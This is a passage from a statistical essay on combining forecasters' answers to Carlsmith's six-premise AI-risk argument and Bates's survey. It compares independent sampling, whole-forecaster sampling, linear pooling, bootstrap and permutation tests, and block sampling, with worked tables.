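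Bates replied that 0.4% seemed to him the better summary, because the arithmetic mean in effect rounds Aida's one in a million up to around 1%. The arithmetic mean does barely distinguish between those two values. If Aida's total were 1%, the mean would be 47.6% instead of 47.1%. But if she and Bjorn are equally likely to be right, that insensitivity is appropriate, because a bet on the catastrophe would depend almost entirely on whether Bjorn is right. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.4% to 0.04% if Aida's total were one in a hundred million instead of one in a million, even though she would be practically certain in both cases that the catastrophe won't happen.

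The comment's better point is that drawing each premise separately assumes Aida and Bjorn each have a 50% chance of being right on every premise, independently of the others. Each would then have a 78% chance of being right about two, three or four of the six. But Bjorn's estimates are higher on all six premises. If a coin toss decided who was higher on each premise, the same person would be higher on all six in only one in 32 panels. The commenter thought it more likely that the two have different models of the world, which affect all their answers, so learning that Bjorn was wrong about one premise should reduce the weight given to his other answers.

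That doesn't quite establish the 47%. A person with a mistaken model can still be right about a premise or two, and the commenter didn't go as far as endorsing the arithmetic mean of the totals. But even an analyst with little confidence in whole views would get a much higher estimate by including them. Giving a 10% chance to one forecaster being right throughout and 90% to the premise-by-premise mixture produces an estimate of about 7%, nearly three times the 2.6%.

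### More premises, larger gap

Aida and Bjorn are an extreme case, with a perfect correlation and very different answers. To approximate the effect of weaker correlations, suppose that the logarithms of the panel's answers follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. The logarithm of each product is then also normal. If it has mean m and variance V, the arithmetic mean of the products is exp(m + V/2).

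Pairing can't change m, for the same reason that it can't change the geometric mean. But it does change V. Under independent sampling, V is the sum of the variances of the separate log answers. For whole forecasters, V also includes the covariance between every two premises, counting each pair in both orders. The ratio between the two arithmetic means is therefore

mean with whole forecasters / mean with independent sampling = exp(½ × Σ Cov(log X_i, log X_j)), summing over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

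If all n premises have the same log standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation ρ, this becomes exp(½ × n(n − 1) × ρσ²). The factor n(n − 1) is the number of ordered pairs, which grows much faster than n. Three premises have 6 ordered pairs, six have 30 and ten have 90.

A log standard deviation of σ = 0.5 is a moderate amount of disagreement. If the median answer is 40%, about two thirds of the panel is between 24% and 66%. A correlation of ρ = 0.2 is too weak to notice in a scatter plot of a few dozen answers. With these values, keeping each forecaster's answers together gives a mean 1.05 times as high as independent sampling for two premises, 1.16 times for three, 2.1 times for six and 9.5 times for ten. The choice of sampling method therefore matters more when an analyst splits an argument into more steps.

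The approximation lets probabilities exceed 100%. With σ = 0.5, about 3% of the imaginary answers are above 100% when the median is 40%, and about a third are when the median is 80%. Since unusually high products contribute most to an arithmetic mean, the formula tends to overstate the gap.

The formula's overstatement is tolerable when disagreement is moderate. In a hypothetical panel, every answer is either 30% or 81.5%, which gives the same σ of 0.5 without any impossible probabilities. A fifth of the forecasters give the same answer on every premise, half of them always 30% and half always 81.5%. The others choose between the two answers at random on each premise. Each pair of premises then has a correlation of 0.2. The exact factors are 1.13 for three premises and 1.8 for six, while the formula gives 1.16 and 2.1.

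The formula is useless for Aida and Bjorn, because it gives a factor of about 360 million when the real one is 18. It also doesn't account for the factor's upper limit. A product of probabilities can't be higher than the smallest of them, so the whole-forecaster mean can't exceed the lowest column mean. For Aida and Bjorn, the lowest column mean is 54.5%, which limits the factor to about 21.

The same covariances also affect the spread of the estimates. In the example with six premises, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2, the variance of the log products is 1.5 under independent sampling and 3.0 with whole forecasters. About 3% of synthetic forecasters have a product more than ten times the median, and about 3% have one less than a tenth of the median. For whole forecasters, each share is about 9%. When the correlation is positive, independent sampling therefore makes both very high and very low estimates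 rarer.

This complicates Bates's claim that slightly more than half of the products are below 3%. In the lognormal approximation, both methods give the same median, so a claim about a threshold near the median could still hold with a fair amount of correlation, even if the mean doubled. But real answers needn't fit that approximation. In Aida and Bjorn's case, half of the real forecasters are below 3%, compared with 89% of the synthetic ones.

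### How far one outlier reaches

Suppose one forecaster in ten gives near-zero answers on two premises. Whole-forecaster sampling draws this person 10% of the time, so 10% of the products are near zero. Independent sampling draws the answer to each premise separately, so the probability of picking at least one near-zero answer is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

Thorstad is almost exactly this forecaster. Among the ten complete sets of answers to Carlsmith's premises, his has the only answer below 15% on alignment difficulty (0.1%) and the only one below 20% on disempowerment (0.5%). At least 19% of synthetic forecasters therefore have an overall risk of 0.5% or less, because they include at least one of these two answers. Only 1% include both, so his answers lower more of the combined estimates, but usually by less than his full set of answers would.

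If nine forecasters agreed and a tenth, a sceptic, gave near-zero answers on two of the six premises, the sceptic would reduce the whole-forecaster mean by 10% and the independent-sampling mean by 19%. With near-zero answers on all six premises, the reductions would be 10% and 47%. The whole-forecaster reduction would stay at 10% because a single near-zero answer already makes the product of the sceptic's answers negligible.

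The opposite happens with a lone pessimist. If nine forecasters answer 50% on all six premises, for a product of 1.6% each, and a tenth answers 99% on all six, the whole-forecaster mean is 10.8%, most of it from the pessimist. Under independent sampling the mean is 2.7%, because a synthetic forecaster needs high answers on every premise to reach a high product, and the chance of drawing all six from the pessimist is one in a million.

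Bates's point that one low answer makes the whole product low also applies to real forecasters, but the share of them with a low answer depends on which answers came from the same person. Suppose again that a tenth of the answers to each of the six premises are very low, so that 47% of synthetic forecasters have at least one. The share of real forecasters with at least one would be 10% if the same tenth of the panel gave all the low answers, and 60% if a different tenth gave them for each premise.

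## Drawing whole forecasters

Whole-forecaster sampling keeps each row of the response table intact. With ten complete rows and equal weights, it doesn't need a simulation, because there are only ten possible products, each with a 10% chance. Listing them shows how far apart the panel's views are.

A related procedure, bootstrapping whole forecasters, shows how much the panel's average depends on who happened to be on it. The analyst draws ten forecasters with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, averages the new panel's estimates, and repeats this thousands of times.

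### How far the average depends on the panel

Statisticians call this version the cluster bootstrap, where a cluster is a group of measurements that belong together. Vanderbilt Biostatistics' *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* uses the example of measurements from patients in several hospitals. The cluster bootstrap draws hospitals with replacement and keeps all the data from each hospital drawn. In the response table, a cluster is one forecaster's row.

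*Bootstrapping clustered data* (Field and Welsh, 2007), the standard source, shows that the cluster bootstrap gives consistent estimates under two different models of clustered data, which means the estimates approach the right values as the amount of data grows. Carlsmith's panel has only ten rows, so bootstrapping it gives only a rough guide.

The ten people with complete rows put the overall risk at 12.7% on average. The bootstrap standard error of this average is about 6 percentage points, and about 90% of resampled panels average between 4% and 24%. Much of this variation comes from how often Kokotajlo is drawn, since he stated 65%. He is missing from 35% of the resampled panels, and these average about 7%.

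If Carlsmith had asked 1,000 people with the same mix of opinions, single draws would still range from practically zero to 65%, but the standard error of the average would fall to about 0.6 points. Reporting that standard error as the panel's uncertainty about AI risk would therefore make a large disagreement look like near-certainty.

The bootstrap also treats the reviewers as a random sample from some larger group, so it can't correct for how Carlsmith chose them.

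### Assuming a premise true changes the weights

Averaging the products of whole rows is a form of linear opinion pool, a weighted average of different people's probability distributions. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to work by Stone in the early 1960s. The pool treats each forecaster's view as a rival hypothesis, weighted by the probability that it is right.

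Evidence changes the probabilities of rival hypotheses. If premise 1 turns out to be true, this favours the forecasters who expected it, so their answers to premise 2 should count for more. Write wᵢ for forecaster i's starting weight and pᵢₖ for that person's answer to premise k. The pooled probability of premise k, given all the earlier premises, is

P(k | 1, …, k−1) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ₁ pᵢ₂ … pᵢₖ / Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ₁ pᵢ₂ … pᵢ₍ₖ₋₁₎

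The numerator is the pooled probability that the first k premises are all true, and the denominator is the pooled probability that the first k − 1 are all true. For the first premise, the denominator is the sum of the weights, which is 1.

Aida answers 10% on every premise, and Bjorn answers 99%. They start with equal weights, so the pooled probability of premise 1 is 54.5%. If premise 1 is true, Bjorn's weight rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10), or 91%. The pooled probability of premise 2 is then (0.99² + 0.10²) / (0.99 + 0.10), which is also about 91%.

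| Premise | Bjorn's weight once the earlier premises are true | Pooled probability | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 90.8% | 90.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 99.0% | 98.1% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 54.5% |
| 6 | 99.999% | 99.0% | 54.5% |

The six pooled probabilities multiply to 47%, the average of Aida's product and Bjorn's. Independent sampling never makes this update, so it gives Aida's answer to the sixth premise the same weight as Bjorn's even after five premises she considered unlikely have come true.

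The update is smaller for Carlsmith's panel, and it doesn't always raise the probability. The ten answers on incentives average 68.5%, but the pooled probability of strong incentives, given timelines, is 65.8%. Anon 1 and Thorstad, who gave only 50% and 20% for incentives, gain weight because they considered APS systems likely to become feasible. By the fifth premise, the weights favour the pessimists. Kokotajlo and Lifland together hold 54% of the weight and Thorstad has almost none, so the pooled probability of disempowerment is 71%, compared with a column average of 52%.

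The order of averaging and conditioning can change the estimate. Suppose a funder wants to know the risk if APS systems become feasible. An analyst might delete the timelines column, multiply each forecaster's other five answers and average the ten products, which gives 15.2%. The formula gives 17.0% because it gives more weight to forecasters who thought APS systems were more likely. Deleting the column is reasonable if a forecaster's answer on timelines is no evidence of whether they are right about the later premises, but the analyst is then no longer treating each row as a single hypothesis.

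*Combining Evidence* (2022) explains that a linear pool remains a weighted average of the individual forecasts after an update, but with new weights. A logarithmic pool, which averages the logarithms of probabilities, keeps its original weights. For a yes/no question, it is the same as the geometric mean of odds. If Aida and Bjorn's argument had only two premises, the logarithmic pool would still weight them equally given premise 1, and would put premise 2 at 77%. Constant weights are convenient, but *Combining Evidence* argues that other properties of logarithmic pooling make it unsuitable for combining evidence.

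### What keeping rows together costs

Sampling whole forecasters from a table of ten rows gives at most ten distinct results, so the share of estimates above any threshold can only be a multiple of 10%. None of the ten products is above 50%, but Kokotajlo's stated total is, so the share above 50% is either 0% or 10%, depending on which of his numbers the analyst uses. Independent sampling produces a much smoother distribution from the same table.

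The average also depends heavily on a few people. Kokotajlo's stated total contributes just over half of the panel's 12.7%, and the other nine forecasters average 6.9%. This dependence is appropriate if all ten are equally credible, but weighting them equally is a substantive assumption.

A more basic problem is that each draw treats one person as right about everything, so the pool leaves out the possibility that Aida is right about alignment and Bjorn is right about disempowerment. If the analyst gave equal weight to whole rows and to the premise-by-premise mixture, the pooled probability of premise 2, given premise 1, would be 73%, about midway between 54.5% and 91%, but the equal weighting would be hard to justify.

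Averaging can also miss what separate pieces of evidence imply together. McAndrew and colleagues report a result by Ranjan and Gneiting that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecast distributions is miscalibrated because it is too spread out. For example, if two forecasters start from even odds and each reaches 90% from different evidence, their combined evidence supports a probability above 90%, but their average is still 90%. Keeping rows together doesn't solve this, because it preserves the links between one person's answers but doesn't show how much evidence different people share.

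Drawing whole forecasters is impossible if nobody answers every premise. Titus and Narayanan nearly had this problem with their sea-level reviewers, most of whom covered only their own specialty.

### When an answer is missing

McAndrew and colleagues list missing predictions and correlated experts among the major challenges in combining forecasts. The two problems are connected here, because an analyst who fills in a forecaster's missing answer must also decide how it relates to that forecaster's other answers.

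Suppose Bjorn leaves the sixth premise blank but gives his overall probability as 94%. If the analyst drops his row, only Aida is left and the panel's estimate is one in a million. If the analyst fills the gap with Aida's 10%, the only other answer for that premise, Bjorn's product becomes 9.5% and the panel's mean becomes 4.8%. If the analyst uses Bjorn's stated total, the mean stays at 47%.

Filling a missing answer from its column reintroduces independent sampling for that cell. The borrowed answer is unrelated to the rest of the person's row, so on average it contributes no covariance. One filled cell in a large table does little harm, but as gaps become more common, more of the supposedly whole rows become synthetic forecasters.

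Another option is to fill in a missing answer with one from a forecaster who answered other premises similarly. This keeps some of the correlation, but the analyst has to decide what counts as similar. Wallace skipped the catastrophe premise in Carlsmith's table. On timelines, his 10% is closest to Aschenbrenner's 25% and Garfinkel's 30%, and their catastrophe answers average 62.5%. On high-impact failures, his 95% is closest to the 90% given by Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose catastrophe answers average 96.5%. The table's ten rows are too few to show which premise better predicts a forecaster's catastrophe answer.

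The choice hardly matters for Wallace. His five answers multiply to 1.7%, so filling the gap with any answer from the column gives a product between 0.9% and 1.7%. His stated total is 2%, slightly more than the product would be even if catastrophe were certain, perhaps because he rounded up. An analyst can't recover his missing answer by dividing the total by the product of the other five, because that gives 117%.

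Dropping incomplete rows is simple and keeps the remaining rows intact, but it is harmless only if the people with missing answers resemble the others, and in this table they don't. Soares, whose "above 77%" is the highest total, has an incomplete row because he used his own three-premise argument, and he objected to long chains of premises. Dropping his row therefore removes a view closely connected to his reason for not answering all six questions. Anon 2, whose row is also incomplete, has one of the lowest totals.

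Soares's three probabilities (85%, 95% and 95%) multiply to 76.7%. An average of products can still include that figure, because it needs only one product per person, however many premises that person used. But independent sampling from six columns can use little more than his answer on timelines.

### Stated totals

Using everyone's stated total is the easiest way to include all thirteen people. If we take Soares's "above 77%" as 77% and Anon 2's bound as 0.001%, the average is 15.9%, compared with 12.7% for the ten complete rows. Most of the increase comes from Soares, because the other twelve average 10.8%.

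But a forecaster's stated total can differ from the product of their answers. The products of the ten complete rows average 10.6%, about two points less than the average of the stated totals. Almost all of the gap is due to Kokotajlo, whose answers multiply to 43.5% instead of the 65% he stated.

One possible reason for Kokotajlo's gap is that his total includes catastrophes that bypass one of the premises. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound because it leaves these out. Lifland, for example, gave 30% for the argument's catastrophe and roughly 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. To explain Kokotajlo's gap by themselves, the catastrophes that bypass a premise would have to add a lot to his total. If he expected none without APS systems, he would have to give a 64% chance of one in the futures where APS systems become feasible but a later premise fails.

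The gap could also mean that he didn't trust the product of his answers. He worried about long chains of premises, so the 65% may be his considered view, and the premise answers may be his attempt to fit that view into Carlsmith's format. For the product to reach 65% with timelines kept at 77%, his other five answers would have to multiply to 84% instead of 57%. Or the total might include evidence that none of the premises captures, such as other people's opinions. In his review, he argued for giving pessimists at least minimal deference.

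If the extra risk comes from routes outside the six-premise argument, 43.5% is still his answer to that argument. If he distrusted the premise answers, 65% better summarizes what he believed, and the row is a poor record of his joint view. The stated total doesn't show which premise to change, so it can't be used in the updating formula.

Stated totals seem better for summarizing what the panel thought about the overall risk, provided everyone means the same catastrophe. The analyst should use products from the complete rows to measure how independent sampling changes the answers. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of separating people's answers with the effect of asking them a different question.

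### Running a model once for each forecaster

An analyst can also run the model separately for each forecaster and leave the results uncombined, an approach Keith (1996) discussed in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* This avoids choosing weights and shows whether the experts' disagreements change the answer, since two experts may differ on several premises and still reach nearly the same total.

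Research on river restoration also supports this approach. When experts' judgments differ because they belong to different schools of thought, it may be best to analyse the effects of each judgment separately instead of combining them, according to *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*.

Reporting a separate result for each forecaster can be impractical. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, a paper on predicting patient survival, accepts that separate results are sometimes reasonable but notes that a larger model often needs a single distribution as its input. If that model has other uncertain parts, running every combination for every expert can produce too many scenarios for a decision-maker to use. Ten forecasters and three versions of a model already produce 30 results to compare.

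Some recent AI forecasts run separate simulations for different forecasters. They predict when AI systems will reach certain abilities, not the probability of catastrophe, but they also have to deal with links between one person's answers. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would develop a "superhuman coder", a system that can do all the coding work of the company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. One of their models starts when AI systems reach a high score on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to overcome seven remaining gaps. They ran this model separately with Lifland's estimates, with Jurkovic's, and with an aggregate from professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

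| Gap to overcome (median estimate, in months of progress at the 2024 rate) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

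Jurkovic's estimate is never higher than Lifland's, and FutureSearch's is the highest for every gap except the first. The medians add up to roughly 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. Because these estimates are added instead of multiplied, drawing each gap separately from the three columns would keep the average total at 50 months. But it would reduce the standard deviation of the totals from about 18 months to 10, hiding much of the disagreement. The FutureSearch column already hides some disagreement because it combines several people's estimates.

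The model's median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. After considering factors outside the model, Lifland himself forecast 2030, so his stated forecast differed from the one calculated from his estimates, as Kokotajlo's did in Carlsmith's table.

Kokotajlo and Lifland later worked together on a successor model, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives separate parameters and forecasts for each of them and for their colleague Brendan Halstead. The forecasts are for when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update includes a simple version of the model with three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently makes coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus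 one doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-times speed-up. The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

Survey data from the AI company Anthropic had suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would have given Kokotajlo 15 months instead of 21. He chose 5 months partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, who thought progress was slower. Running the model separately for each person preserves Kokotajlo's joint view, but part of that view came from Lifland, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who formed their views independently.

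## How large the loss is in two sets of real answers

A commenter on Bates's essay proposed a check that also shows how much independent sampling changes an estimate. The analyst multiplies each person's own answers together, then does the same for synthetic forecasters, who might combine Alice's first answer with Bob's second and Carol's third. If people's answers to different premises are unrelated, the two sets of products should have the same distribution.

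### Shuffling the columns

A small panel will show some gap by chance, and a permutation test measures how large that gap is likely to be. The analyst leaves the first column of answers alone, shuffles each of the others among the forecasters, multiplies across the new rows and averages the products. The analyst repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one. If this almost never happens, the real pairing of answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

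Shuffling leaves every column average unchanged, so the shuffled averages centre on the mean under independent sampling.

Aida and Bjorn's answers can be arranged in 32 ways with the first column fixed. Only the original arrangement has an average product of 47%, so a shuffle matches the real average one time in 32, or about 3%. With two people, the chance can be this low only because Bjorn's answer is higher on all six premises.

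### Bates's respondents

Bates ran the comparison, without the permutation test, when the commenter suggested it:

| Average used | Synthetic forecasters | Real respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

He took this to mean that correlated answers might be lowering his result by about 50%, "give or take". He thought an error of this size might be too large to ignore but didn't clearly invalidate the method, and that it was tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

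The synthetic arithmetic mean is 44% below the real one, so "about 50%" is a fair description of the loss for that average. Whether that loss is tolerable depends on the question. The two means are of the same order of magnitude, but the Future Fund had asked for a probability and had put its own at 15%. The synthetic mean is well below that and the real one is slightly above it, so the choice of sampling method determines whether the survey average implies more or less risk than the Fund estimated.

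He also multiplied the arithmetic means of the six columns and got 9.74%. He attributed the small difference from 9.65% to missing answers, but random noise alone could explain it. Judging by the distribution he reported, his simulated products probably had a standard deviation of around 15 percentage points, so the average of 5,000 of them would typically be off by about 0.2 points.

Missing answers matter more for the 17.3%. If his spreadsheet skipped blank cells when multiplying, it in effect counted each one as 100%, which would make the real respondents' products too high. But this probably can't explain the whole gap. A typical column average in his survey was about 68%, so counting one blank as 100% would raise a person's product by roughly half. Even if all 42 respondents had left one question blank, the correction would only reduce 17.3% to about 12%.

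Luck is also unlikely to explain the difference. The real average is more than 7 points above the synthetic one, while the average of 42 shuffled rows would typically vary by a little over 2 points, given a standard deviation of 15 points for a single product. This is a rough calculation from summary figures, and the permutation test on the individual answers would be better.

The rise in the geometric mean of odds, from 1.6% to 2.3%, is harder to interpret. Re-pairing the same answers changes this average only when some of the products aren't small. The average would rise this much only if several respondents' products were very close to 100%. That's possible, but some of the rise may come from missing answers or from the approximation Bates used because his computer couldn't calculate the geometric mean of 5,000 results directly.

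Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk were much higher than their premise answers imply, a larger discrepancy that is unrelated to sampling. The geometric mean of odds was 23.2% for the direct estimates, ten times the 2.3% from the same people's premise answers. Many respondents evidently didn't believe the product of their own answers, or hadn't worked it out. The discrepancy is much smaller if you multiply the six column averages, because those averages don't show that some respondents' own answers multiply to almost nothing. That product is 18.7%, close enough to 23.2% that Bates considered the answers consistent.

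He didn't give the share of real respondents whose products were below 3%, which would be the best check on his claim that the true risk is probably that low.

### A matrix of small correlations

In reply to the commenter who had proposed Aida and Bjorn, Bates posted a table of the correlations between each pair of premises and highlighted those that were statistically significant at the 5% level. There were more significant correlations than chance would produce, and more were positive than negative. He accepted this as some evidence of a general tendency towards optimism or pessimism. But most of the significant correlations involved the alignment premise, and he concluded that assuming independence was reasonable. The commenter found this reassuring.

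It shouldn't have been very reassuring, because a significance test with 42 respondents usually misses correlations of the size that matters here. A correlation in the sample has to reach about 0.30 to be significant. If the true correlation between two premises were 0.2, the test would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

Six premises form fifteen pairs, and small correlations in many of them add up. In the earlier hypothetical panel where every answer was 30% or 81.5%, a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of premises made the whole-forecaster mean 1.8 times the synthetic mean. That is almost exactly the ratio in Bates's survey, so the loss he found is compatible with a correlation matrix that has few significant entries.

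Another commenter objected that he should have correlated the logarithms of the answers, since the model multiplies them. Logarithms are appropriate for claims about orders of magnitude, such as how many products are below 3%, but ordinary covariances are the relevant ones for the arithmetic mean. Logarithms also give tiny answers a lot of weight. On a log scale, the difference between 0.1% and 1% is as large as the difference between 10% and 100%, so a single sceptic can create a strong correlation.

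The same commenter suspected that a few optimists were having too much influence. Bates responded by counting how many of the 42 respondents had given answers below 10%:

| Answers below 10% | Respondents | Expected if low answers were spread at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 26.2 |
| One | 5 | 12.8 |
| Two | 2 | 2.6 |
| Three or more | 3 | 0.3 |

The last column assumes that everyone answered all six questions. He saw some sign of correlated optimism in his counts, but not enough to change his conclusion that low-risk worlds are more likely than high-risk ones.

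The counts are more damaging, because he explained the low results by saying that one low pick is enough to make a product low. Only 10 of the 42 real respondents (24%) gave any answer below 10%, while at least 37% of synthetic forecasters would have one.

### Merging premises and trimming answers

Bates also ran a shorter version of the model, originally to see whether some premises were redundant. He merged disempowerment with existential catastrophe, and incentives with high-impact inputs, leaving four premises. Very low products became somewhat rarer, and the geometric mean of odds barely changed. He later cited this as evidence that correlation between some premises doesn't fundamentally alter the distribution.

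Merging two premises is a sensible way to preserve part of the correlation, because it keeps each person's answers to them together. But neither merged pair includes the alignment premise, where he had found most of the correlation. The steady geometric mean isn't much evidence either, since pairing barely affects it here.

Trimming the extreme answers had a much larger effect. A commenter pointed out that a group estimating nuclear risk had dropped the highest and lowest forecast for each step before averaging, and asked what would happen if Bates removed the most extreme answers. Bates dropped the top and bottom 10% of every column, about four answers at each end, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He called this an important limitation he had overlooked. After trimming, only the premise about disempowerment still had answers spanning an order of magnitude, so his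 explanation for the low results no longer really applied.

This means the 1.6% depends more on a handful of low answers per premise than on how the answers are paired. It doesn't show that the low answers were wrong, and the trimmed figure still comes from independent sampling.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

The figures below come from running the same comparison on the ten complete rows of Carlsmith's table. They are new calculations, and none of the reviewers reported them.

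| | Whole forecasters | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Standard deviation | 13.9 points | 6.7 points |
| Share of products at 30% or more | 2 in 10 | about 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean and slightly more than doubles the standard deviation, but hardly changes the geometric mean of odds.

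The two real products of at least 30% are Kokotajlo's 43.5% and Lifland's 30.01%. Lifland's is so close to the threshold that raising it to 31% would reduce the real share to one in ten. Independent sampling can produce a higher product than either, because combining the highest answer in each column gives 54%, but only about 10,000 of the million possible combinations reach 30%.

Bates's survey assumed that AGI exists, so leaving out the timelines premise allows a closer comparison. The remaining five answers give a mean of 15.2% for whole forecasters and 9.0% for independent sampling. The ratio is 1.7, compared with 1.8 in the survey. Independent sampling lowers the mean by a bit over 40% in both cases, though the similarity is partly a coincidence because the panels answered different questions.

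The permutation test suggests that the gap in Carlsmith's table isn't due to luck. Across shuffled panels, the average product has a mean of 5.6% and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, both of which can be calculated exactly without shuffling. The real average of 10.6% is about four standard deviations higher. The shuffled averages are skewed towards high values, so a bell curve would understate the chance of a shuffle reaching 10.6%. An approximation that allows for the skew suggests that this chance is no more than about one in a thousand.

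These are the correlations between the premises:

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | −0.41 | | | | |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.47 | 0.34 | | | |
| High-impact failures | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.33 | | |
| Disempowerment | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.25 | |
| Catastrophe | 0.59 | −0.18 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Twelve of the fifteen correlations are positive, and the average is 0.29. The correlation between alignment difficulty and disempowerment is by far the strongest. Reviewers who expected alignment to be hard also tended to expect humanity to fail to contain the systems that went wrong.

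The clearest negative correlation is between timelines and incentives. Anon 1 was the most confident that APS systems would become feasible but gave incentives only 50%, whereas Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel doubted that they would and gave incentives 80%. The correlation is only slightly weaker without Thorstad, who gave timelines 75% and incentives 20%.

A commenter asked Bates how much of the variation in his survey lay along a single dimension, such as optimism to pessimism. In Carlsmith's table, once the columns are rescaled to have equal spread, the best single dimension accounts for about 44% of the variation, and people higher on it tend to give higher answers on all six premises. If the answers were unrelated, the figure would be 17% in a very large panel, but in a panel of ten it could be well above that by chance.

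### Adding up the pairs

The ratio between the two means can be split into contributions from pairs of premises:

mean with whole forecasters / mean with independent sampling = 1 + Σ Cov(X_i, X_j) / (E[X_i]E[X_j]) + terms for three or more premises

The sum counts each of the fifteen pairs once. In Carlsmith's table, the pair of alignment difficulty and disempowerment contributes 0.26. The other fourteen pairs contribute a net 0.52, with three of them negative and none above 0.1. Combinations of three or more premises add the last 0.11, which brings the ratio to 1.89.

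Highlighting only the significant correlations would have hidden most of this. With ten forecasters, a correlation has to reach 0.632 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation between alignment difficulty and disempowerment is above that threshold, and the one between incentives and high-impact failures is just below it, at 0.631. An analyst who drew the significant pair from the same forecaster and the other four premises separately would get a mean of 7.0%, less than a third of the way from 5.6% to 10.6%.

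Merging the premises as Bates did would recover even less of the gap. Keeping each reviewer's answers on disempowerment and catastrophe together, and likewise those on incentives and high-impact failures, gives 6.2%, which leaves nearly 90% of the gap in this table. The correlations in Bates's survey may have been different.

### What ten people can show

The size of the effect depends heavily on who is in the table. These are the ratios after leaving out particular forecasters:

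| Left out | Whole-forecaster mean | Independent-sampling mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.6% | 5.6% | 1.9 |
| Kokotajlo | 6.9% | 4.2% | 1.7 |
| Thorstad | 11.8% | 7.5% | 1.6 |
| Kokotajlo and Thorstad | 7.8% | 5.7% | 1.35 |
| Anon 1 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 2.2 |

On the later premises, Kokotajlo is the most consistent pessimist and Thorstad is one of the most consistent optimists, so they produce much of the covariance. Anon 1 reduces it because a single answer of 10% for high-impact failures offsets several high answers. Lifland has the second-highest product, but the ratio stays at 1.9 without him.

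Without Kokotajlo and Thorstad, the average for the other eight forecasters is about two standard deviations above the average for their shuffled panels. That's suggestive, but much weaker than the result for all ten. The correlation between alignment difficulty and disempowerment is still 0.87, so the link between those two premises doesn't depend on the two extreme forecasters.

The 10.6% has a bootstrap standard error of about 4.4 points, so the 5.6% from independent sampling is only slightly more than one standard error below it. This doesn't contradict the permutation test, because resampling the panel moves both means up and down together. A panel with more pessimists has higher column averages as well as higher products.

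Leaving out each of the ten forecasters in turn gives ratios from 1.6 to 2.2. The ratio's standard error, calculated from these results with the jackknife method, is about 0.6. The ten rows are therefore good evidence that each of these forecasters' answers should be kept together, but they are a weak guide to how large the ratio would be for another panel. If other forecasters disagreed to a similar extent, reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take about 80 complete rows.

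## Modelling the correlation explicitly

Independent sampling discards all the links between one person's answers. Whole-forecaster sampling keeps them, but if ten forecasters answered every question, it can produce only ten different results. An analyst who wants something in between has to specify which links to keep or how strong they should be. Block sampling, a common-factor model and a copula can all do this, and block sampling needs the fewest assumptions.

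### Block sampling

In block sampling, the analyst sorts the premises into blocks, draws one forecaster for each block, and uses that person's answers to every premise in it. This is the same as independent sampling if each premise has its own block, and the same as whole-forecaster sampling if all six premises share one.

In Carlsmith's table, alignment difficulty and disempowerment are the obvious premises to draw together as a block, because their correlation is 0.91. Across the ten complete rows, the product of the two answers averages 33.4% when both come from the same row, compared with 26.5% when they are drawn separately. The averages of the other four columns multiply to 21.1%, so keeping the pair together raises the mean from 5.6% to 7.0%.

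Larger blocks can recover more of the gap, but the result depends on which premises go together:

| Blocks (premises not listed are drawn separately) | Mean product |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment | 7.0% |
| Timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment | 8.1% |
| Timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment; incentives, high-impact failures and catastrophe | 9.0% |
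| Timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty; high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe | 7.0% |
| All six premises | 10.6% |

The last two groupings before the full row both split the six premises into halves. Cutting the argument in the middle, as someone might without looking at the data, separates alignment difficulty from disempowerment and gives 7.0%. The other split gives 9.0%. An analyst who tries several groupings and keeps the one with the highest mean is partly selecting for chance variation, so it's better to choose the blocks for a stated reason before calculating anything.

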